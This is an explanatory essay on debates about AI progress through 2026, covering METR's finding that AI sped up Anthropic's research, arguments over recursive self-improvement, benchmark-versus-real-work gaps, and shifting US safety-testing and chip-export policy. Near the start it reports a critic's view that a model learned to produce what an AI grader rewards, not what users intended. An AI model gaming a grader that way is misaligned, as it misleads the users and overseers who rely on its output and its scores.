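Romero had concluded in September that "the only benchmark left is reality", because models were doing so well on everything else. They did best on tests where a program can tell whether the model has succeeded. A simulation records whether the attacker controls the network, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these, so progress on them may be faster than on writing or design. Astra's mixed reception is consistent with this. Mowshowitz thought Astra had become very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user intended.

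A single verified success shows that a system can do something. A failure shows much less because, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, it is evidence about one model on one date. But even a perfect score doesn't show how often a system would succeed on work with vague instructions, or how much effort checking the result would take.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months.

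They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Suppose producing a result and checking it each take a researcher five days. An AI that produced the result instantly would double the researcher's output, but a higher score at producing results would not increase it further until checking also became faster.

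## Autumn 2026: what sceptics of rapid progress now argue

The best-known sceptics of autumn 2026 no longer argued that AI had stopped improving. They disputed how fast it was improving, whether it was worth its cost, and whether AI that helps build its successor could set off a runaway process known as recursive self-improvement. Their arguments on these questions were much stronger than any made for a stall.

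### The Stanford panel on the limits of scaling

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, from a panel of 12 chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, came out on 10 November 2026. The Next Web covered it under the headline *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), which many readers must have taken to mean that AI progress had stalled.

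The panel's own wording is narrower. In the first of its 12 main conclusions, reprinted in Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years. It adds that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", and that this is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. According to Constantin, the panel's reasons are that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next gains to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

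This combines the claim about pre-training with a description of what companies had been doing since o1, and does not say that AI has stalled. In its last conclusion, the panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said that if it continues, the next five should surprise us just as much.

The panel also warned that its report would "be out of date by the time you read it". Its account of pre-training was out of date within two weeks, when OpenAI published figures showing that its base models' loss had fallen seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. The constraints may still be real, since a company with enough money can work around a shortage for a while, and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it had used. But the panel's account fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026.

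The April 2026 edition of Stanford's yearly AI Index, which is separate from AI100, was blunter. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes one of its main findings as "Capability is accelerating — not plateauing".

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most discussed evidence of an acceleration came from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic gave them figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and compute, and let them interview staff. It also shared test scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

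METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered the estimate very uncertain and, as Infobae reports, thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Press summaries usually repeated "twice as fast" without the range. Many also left out "well-specified", although METR did not know how far the speed-up extended to vaguer work.

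METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR reached this estimate partly by ruling out other causes, and was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

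Reasoning by elimination has an obvious weakness, because METR would credit AI with the effects of any cause it overlooked. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration, and left open how much came from AI. METR's case may be stronger than this suggests, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

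The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls on Slack, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and METR's own research on how badly people answer such questions.

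Even if the employees were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

If f is 55%, S is about 2, because work that AI can't help with, such as waiting for a training run to finish, soon takes up most of the time.

Anthropic had promised stricter security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which saw both the public assessment and a private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, said Anthropic seemed to have reached the twofold threshold already.

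Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints in full. Publishing the exact causes, he wrote, would show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but a company with something valuable to hide would also make it. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on their cooperation, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra herself asked for far more and better evidence.

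The finding also covers only one company. If every developer had doubled its pace, the best score on the public ECI should have been rising by nearly 30 points a year. Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows about 16. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, became the most thorough critic of the acceleration claim that autumn. He thinks much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. METR's unreleased models are harder to explain that way, but outsiders cannot examine them.

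### Whether the process feeds on itself

In September, before METR had finished, Naam set out his general case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and that some systems are superhuman in narrow areas, and he expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he doubts that AI improving AI can lead to runaway progress. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

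A simple model shows what this means. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce r further units. These produce r² more, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the process sustains itself. If the feedback is a fifth to a tenth of the necessary strength, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI adds only 11–25% to what people would have achieved anyway. An r of 0.5 would double the total, yet each round would still be half the size of the one before.

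So AI could double the pace of research without causing an explosion. In this model, METR's best guess corresponds to an r of about 0.4, because a pace of 2 is 1.67 times the 1.2 that Anthropic would have managed without AI. That is well above Naam's estimate but less than half of what a runaway process needs. The comparison is crude, because r might rise as models improve and the newest models have not yet had their full effect. But it does show that the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is much better than the evidence that there will be an intelligence explosion, which is a separate claim.

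Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's article, took no side. He thought the argument rested on many assumptions and might matter less than people supposed, because AI was already improving so quickly that it would look "godlike" by 2040 with or without an intelligence explosion. Naam admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

### Benchmarks compared with real work

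Naam's second article, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used data that had not existed a year earlier. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths inside the company. It extended them in November. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. Naam compared these results with what the public benchmarks would suggest.

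In METR's data, each doubling of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time corresponds to about five more points on the ECI, so a newer model's time horizon can be estimated from its ECI score alone. Naam found that such estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, but the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The original version of the forecast *AI 2027*, published in 2025, was off by more than a hundredfold.

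These large errors should discourage anyone from telling a manager that AI can now be trusted with a full day's work. But part of the gap arises because METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam mentions this and replies that the gap is much larger than tenfold. But dividing 33 and 41 by ten leaves about three and four, which is two doublings or less.

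An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by an unclear request or a broken tool. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is roughly 70 minutes. If 15% of jobs failed for unrelated reasons, the model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the curve gives that success rate only for tasks of about seven minutes. The horizon would fall tenfold with no change in the model's ability. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't alter his conclusions much. Failures caused by unclear requests also still matter to customers, and people often make unclear requests.

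It matters more whether horizons on real work are growing as fast as those on benchmarks. If they are, the gap is only a delay. At the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 22 months. Naam says they are not, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If growth stayed that slow for a few years, he would be right about nearly everything that matters in this dispute.

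But four months is a short test, since METR's trend implies only about one doubling in that time. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, so a 30-minute job in October may be one that nobody would have delegated in June. Success rates could then stay flat even as the agents got better. Naam can't rule this out from a chart of success by task length, though his critics can't show that it happened either.

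Naam's evidence is also compatible with METR's because METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that is reliable for 16 minutes at a time can save a researcher many hours a week. The two also looked at different companies. Naam used almost no data from Anthropic because it had published so little, which he called irresponsible.

### Marcus and the existing trend

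Gary Marcus, whose essays did much to spread the idea that AI had hit a wall, argued in 2026 that the latest models were close to the existing trend. He was answering people who treated each new release as a break with everything before it. He has a good case on the public numbers, because the best ECI score has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024.

The best reply comes from Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes. He points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than anything they sell, and that the acceleration shows up only when those are included. Anthropic's own estimates rose as it added newer models. The September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, the Haiku 5.5 documentation gave 1.7, and METR got 1.9 with the latest internal models. The drawback of this reply is that outsiders must take the companies' word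 for it.

Whichever of them is right, Marcus's present position is a long way from his September 2025 verdict on GPT-5, that "scaling has lost steam". He now says that the newest models are on a trend that covers more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 every year, so he has accepted that progress continued.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, still regards language models as the wrong path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly from text never gets an adequate model of how the physical world behaves, and so can't plan reliably in it. He would rather train systems on data such as video to predict what happens in the world.

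Some evidence supports him. The AI Index reports that one of the best models could read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026). Most seven-year-olds do better. The great successes of 2026 came in mathematics and software, where a system can get very far by working only with symbols.

These results also make LeCun's view harder to apply, because the systems that produced them were no longer just predictors of text. Their developers had trained them by reinforcement learning and given them tools, and it isn't clear how far his objection still applies to them. Another reply to LeCun is that even if language models aren't the right path, they might be able to do enough research to help people find the missing method. METR's review offers some support for this, but its evidence concerns improvements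 to existing methods, and inventing a new one may be a different kind of work.

### The missing economic effects

The AI100 panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way." It found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, while investment in data centres and chips had surpassed that of earlier booms. This may be the sceptics' most serious argument, because growth in training compute depends on investors, who will eventually want their money back.

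The AI Index reports productivity gains of 14–26% in small studies of customer support and software development. The effects were weaker or negative for work that needs more judgement. In almost every department, fewer than one in ten companies used AI agents. These figures are consistent with no visible effect in national statistics. If AI made 5% of a country's workers 20% more productive, total output would rise by about 1%, spread over several years in which many other things also changed.

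The evidence on jobs is mixed. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises the studies that the AI100 panel cites. By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. Anthropic found no extra unemployment in the most exposed occupations but did find slower hiring of young people. In Denmark, the effect on earnings and hours was zero.

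Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, prefers to look at revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), he calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. He thinks revenue probably understates AI's value because competition from free models keeps prices down.

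The growth rate of combined revenue could have risen without either of the main companies speeding up, because the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies with revenues of 80 and 20 grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue rises from 100 to 480 and then to 2,980, which is 4.8-fold growth in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. Todd recognises this, and says the real question is whether Anthropic can keep up its growth once it makes up most of the total.

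Revenue is good evidence that customers find the products useful. It doesn't refute the panel's point, because a company can multiply its sales and still spend more than it earns, and its customers may not yet be earning more either. But the panel's point is weak evidence about capability, because a business can lose money on a technology that improves every month, particularly if it has to keep replacing expensive models with better ones.

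### Who changed their minds

Garrison Lovely, who wrote the November 2024 article in Obsolete asking whether deep learning was hitting a wall, was among the first to reconsider. In June 2024 he had predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, because he had seen only marginal improvement since GPT-4. By January 2025 reasoning models had persuaded him that he had been wrong, as he explains in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, and the best score on a very hard mathematics benchmark had risen from 2% to 25% in months. He thought the public had missed this progress because few people do graduate-level science.

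Lovely also cited an MIT student's paper claiming that AI had helped materials scientists discover 44% more materials. MIT disowned the paper a few months later, saying it had no confidence in the data. Lovely's conclusion didn't depend on that paper, but people who change their minds can also be careless with evidence that supports their new view.

The METR report changed the views of people who had never believed in a stall. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that they were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same for months.

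George Hotz's reversal is more telling, because he had expected a plateau. Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, now develops the machine-learning library tinygrad. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that earlier in the year he had thought current methods were about to level off (geohot, 2026). He had reasoned that mediocre training data would produce mediocre models, a view he called "dumb" in retrospect.

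Hotz gave reasons from his own work. GPT-6.2 Astra was the only model he tried that passed all the hidden tests for a university programming assignment, and its code was a third as long as its competitors'. Gemini Neon was the first model to beat him at writing kernels, the small, heavily optimised programs that run on graphics chips. These are one man's experiments, but he is an expert at this work and did not want to be outdone.

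Hotz's explanation of the mistake is more useful than the anecdotes. The argument from mediocre data holds only if a model can do no more than imitate what it has read. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that work, however rare they are, so a model can end up better than most of its examples. Hotz now expects developers to keep improving the tasks they train on. He also thinks there is a lot of room for more efficient methods, because the brain learns from very little data. LeCun could use the same fact to argue for a different kind of system.

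Marcus and LeCun have not changed their main conclusion, and nothing in 2026 required them to, since neither a faster trend nor a proved theorem shows that current methods will reach AGI. Naam hasn't changed his either. He has asked Anthropic and the other companies to publish the kind of monthly data OpenAI has released, which could show within a year or so whether horizons on real work are catching up.

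## August 2025 to autumn 2026: what the belief did to government policy

Two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's "AI and crypto czar", wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant the predictions of people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Within about a month, his colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". By then the administration had already dropped federal safety-testing requirements and loosened limits on chip exports, so these beliefs may have done more to justify its policies than to shape them.

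### Sacks's "Goldilocks" post

In a post on 9 August 2025, David Sacks said the doomers had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said the opposite was happening, because the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* gives the date of the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints it in full.

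He then made a concession that is easy to miss: "None of this is to gainsay the progress." He saw strong improvement in quality, usability and value for money at all the top companies, and called it great engineering. He described the situation as "Goldilocks" for these reasons:

- Five large American companies were competing to build the best models. This would help America win the AI race and make a balance of power more likely than a single dominant AGI.
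- No single entity controlled the technology. The dystopia he considered most likely was an alliance of corporate and state power that used safety rules for censorship.
- Open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.
- Startups would build specialised products on top of general models, so no superintelligence would capture all the value.
- People still had to set the AI's goals, give it context and check its output. Predictions of mass job losses were therefore "as overhyped as AGI itself".

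Sacks warned twice that the situation could change, since the race was moving quickly and a few companies might still come to dominate the market.

The post's main claim is therefore that no company was pulling far ahead of the others, not that AI had stalled. This tells us little about how fast they were all improving, because companies can stay close even if none of them makes any progress. Suppose two companies each double the length of task their models can complete every four months, and they alternate releases, with one new model every two months. Each new model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as its rival's, so the lead changes with every release, but both companies improve eightfold in a year.

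Sacks's argument was stronger against people who thought a take-off had already begun. Most people who worried about a take-off expected it later, once AI could do much of the research needed to build its successor, so the absence of one in August 2025 was only weak evidence about whether one would happen in 2027.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, endorsed the post and said he was "quite pleased with GPT-5". He thought the model counted against both the destructive and the utopian extremes. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, was less convinced about jobs, citing a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is also weak evidence, especially since the category includes other technology.

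### Krishnan and "imminent AGI"

Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, went further than Sacks. In the weeks after GPT-5's launch in 2025, he took the model as evidence and wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

This was also a claim about AGI, not about a stall, and its merits depend on what "imminent" means. If Krishnan meant within six months, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for his view, because OpenAI would probably have released something more impressive if AGI had been that close. If he meant within five or ten years, a single release could not prove much. For example, someone might have put the chance of AGI within five years at 30%, and thought a modest step like GPT-5 was 50% likely if AGI was that close and 80% likely if it wasn't. The release should then have lowered their estimate only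 to 21%.

Mowshowitz had warned of this in August in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, writing that the botched launch could give decision-makers in Washington "a very false impression of a lack of AI progress" and lead to poor decisions.

### What the administration had already decided

Many of those decisions were already months old. President Biden had ordered AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors.

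Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts these events and how, in June, the administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. On 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5 came out, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a 23-page strategy covered by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

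GPT-5 can't have caused any of this, but an older belief that AGI was far away might have. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that admires Sacks, quotes a May 2025 podcast in which he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries. But he said people were hyping them to a level "there's simply no evidence for". He therefore already doubted the danger before GPT-5 gave him a new argument.

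Officials gave different reasons in public. Vance and Lutnick objected to regulation because they thought it would hold back innovation, protect large companies or enable censorship. These objections would apply whether AI was improving quickly, slowly or not at all.

### Chip exports

The government decision most plausibly linked to the belief came in August 2025, when the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip in China in return for a share of the revenue. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had suggested these sales could reach $15 billion, which would bring the government $2.25 billion. Transformer attributed the decision partly to Trump's love of a deal, but said Sacks's influence was perhaps more important, because he "clearly does not believe" that transformative AI will arrive soon.

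The reasoning behind this is sound. Export controls cost American companies sales and are meant to prevent a rival from gaining a dangerous lead. Suppose the controls cost $15 billion and losing a race to transformative AI would cost $10 trillion. The controls are worth having if they reduce the chance of losing by more than 0.15 percentage points. Someone who thinks transformative AI is decades away may well conclude that they don't. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* makes this argument explicitly. It defends Trump's decision in December 2025 to approve sales of the more powerful H200, which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had called "nuts".

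However, the officials argued that the controls might backfire, which is a separate reason to oppose them. On 15 July, more than three weeks before GPT-5, Sacks was already defending the resumption of H20 sales as a way to take business from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Krishnan made the same case in September. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* quotes him as saying "the metric is market share", and reports his argument that American exports slow Huawei down by reducing its revenue. Earlier the same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that the chips would help China build better models, and that America would eventually lose market share as a result.

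That month, Sacks also urged senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad (Mintz, *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, 2025).

Transformer's link is therefore an inference about Sacks's motives. It's plausible, because someone who expected superintelligence within a few years would be unlikely to measure the race by market share. But the timing shows that the H20 policy did not depend on GPT-5, and the Huawei argument could persuade someone who expected AGI soon if they thought Huawei would otherwise catch up.

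### State laws

The evidence for a link is weaker still for the administration's campaign against state AI laws, which also began before GPT-5. Republicans in Congress had proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules instead. The order called for American companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026). By spring 2026 officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon their own bills, according to Platformer.

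At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the AI race. He blamed Western pessimism about AI, citing a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. None of these sources links the campaign to a belief that progress had stalled. Sacks's warning makes more sense if AI keeps improving, because falling behind matters less when a technology has stopped advancing.

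### The reversal of spring 2026

The administration changed course on testing after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, the model that took over a simulated company network in the UK government's tests. Anthropic gave about 50 companies access and planned to extend this to 120. The White House opposed the expansion, mainly for security reasons. Officials also began discussing an executive order to set up a working group on AI oversight. One option was a formal government review of new models. The same week, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The renamed testing centre was to carry out the reviews.

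Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described this as the quiet return of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. It also described the policy as confused. The administration was trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. One group of officials was removing Anthropic's models from government while another was giving more agencies access to Mythos. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

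On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The process was voluntary and gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

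Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used other powers when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI agreed to release it in stages.

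This sequence is the best evidence that beliefs about capability did affect policy. The president who had scrapped pre-release testing asked for it back within 17 months, after seeing what a new model could do. But officials were reacting to a particular danger, a model that was very good at breaking into computers, and someone could support the new policy and still think AGI was decades away. The reversal therefore shows that the 2025 policy rested partly on a low estimate of the risk, but not that it rested on a belief in a plateau.

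Some of the change in policy may also reflect who was making the decisions, rather than anyone changing their mind. Sacks had left his White House post in March for a seat on the president's council of science and technology advisers, and by June Krishnan was preparing to leave too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes influence passing to a wider group that included Lutnick. Lutnick himself, however, seems to have changed his mind. In June 2025 he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and a year later his department took two of the most capable models in the world offline.

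### How far the new policy went

The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing by 3 August 2026, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than five weeks later, the White House still hadn't published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits. The same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one, and that the order imposes no obligations on companies. The change of name is therefore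 poor evidence of what officials expected AI to do, including whether they still thought AGI was overhyped.

The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) but gained little new capacity. In November, an Associated Press investigation, carried in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

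Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money. The article doesn't link the centre's weakness to a belief that AI had stalled. That would be a strange explanation by then, because the White House had just created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton.

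The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when the administration met the companies that had signed it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by the end of the year they would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aimed to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance. These promises are more specific than the ones the companies made in September, but the companies are still free to break them.

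Congress may make some of this compulsory. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that before the November elections, senators of both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe and let companies appeal to a federal court. The Democrats won those elections and were planning bills on independent testing and companies' liability for harm.

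### Why Sacks did not change his position

Sacks defended the directive against Anthropic the day after the Commerce Department issued it, saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". But when the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, he objected that Trump had been right a year earlier to favour innovation, and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril".

He then opposed each proposal for compulsory review. In August he called Amodei's plan for federal oversight a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China won the race. In September he said that developers were responsible for the safety of their models and that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin (2026) reports in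 *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wanted the threat of lawsuits, rather than an approval process, to discipline companies, and that he told Anthropic and OpenAI they could slow down without asking for anything in return.

By November Sacks had also changed how he talked about capability. On a podcast that Freedom Bunker quotes, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it for censorship. He said this would be "infinitely more powerful" than the pressure on social media companies during the pandemic "because we're talking about superintelligence here".

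In August 2025 Sacks argued against alarm partly because superintelligence wasn't arriving. Fifteen months later he treated superintelligence as a reason to keep the government away from AI. His view of the technology seems to have changed but his conclusion didn't, as one would expect if that view had never been the main reason for it. His fear of government censorship was consistent across both arguments, and it explains his position better than any forecast about AI does.

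### The UK and the EU

There is no good evidence of a similar pattern in Britain or the European Union, though that does not rule one out. The little evidence about Britain suggests the opposite. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Cowen found the British government "AGI-pilled", or persuaded that AGI might come soon, the same month he endorsed Sacks's post. "At Downing Street, I didn't have to shake people", he said. This is one visitor's impression, but Britain also kept funding AISI, which continued to test Mythos Preview and other models through 2026. Officials in Washington were reportedly considering a review process similar to one Britain was developing.

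Companies in the EU will face the kind of liability that Sacks recommends. Constantin points out that the EU had already chosen strict product-liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026. These rules don't depend on a forecast of AI progress, because they make a company pay for harm its product causes, however capable the product is.

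## The case that the belief harmed safety preparation

Most safety measures, though not product-liability rules, require a forecast of AI progress, because someone has to decide what to build and how soon to start. Anyone who thinks AI has stopped improving may start too late. The case that this belief harmed preparation combines two easily confused claims. The first is that wrongly assuming a stall does more harm than wrongly assuming continued progress. The second is that people prepared less in 2024 and 2025 because they believed AI had stalled. The argument for the first claim is fairly good, though it needs a premise that people tend to leave out. The evidence for the second is much weaker.

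### The argument from unequal costs

The argument has three premises:

1. Safeguards, tests and laws take months or years to build.
2. AI may become much more capable in the meantime.
3. Being unprepared for more capable AI would do more damage than preparing for AI that never arrives.

If all three are true, people should prepare unless they are nearly certain that AI has stalled.

The first premise, that preparation takes time, is hard to dispute. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. Language models drafted most of that report, and people checked it. Even describing the technology takes time. In a February 2026 report based on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues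 wrote that AI agents could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that same month, and METR estimated that it could complete tasks of roughly 70 minutes at the same success rate.

For the second premise, suppose that a government needs 18 months to write a rule, and that the best models have a time horizon of one hour when it starts. How far the horizon has moved by the end depends on how fast it doubles:

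| Pace of progress | Growth in 18 months | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | none | none |
| Doubling every seven months | 6-fold | 35-fold |
| Doubling every four months | 23-fold | 512-fold |

By the time the rule arrives, horizons are therefore one hour, six hours or 23 hours, depending on the growth rate. METR's estimates recently grew faster than any of these rates, rising at least 16-fold in the 13 months to March 2026, though the estimates for single models are imprecise.

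A model's danger does not grow in proportion to its time horizon. A filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions might work just as well on the newer model, whose horizon is 23 times as long. But a rule that relies on AI being unable to finish a day-long hacking job would be obsolete before it came into force.

The third premise needs more care, because it says nothing about whether the preparation would work. In a fuller version, preparing is worthwhile when

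p × e × L > C

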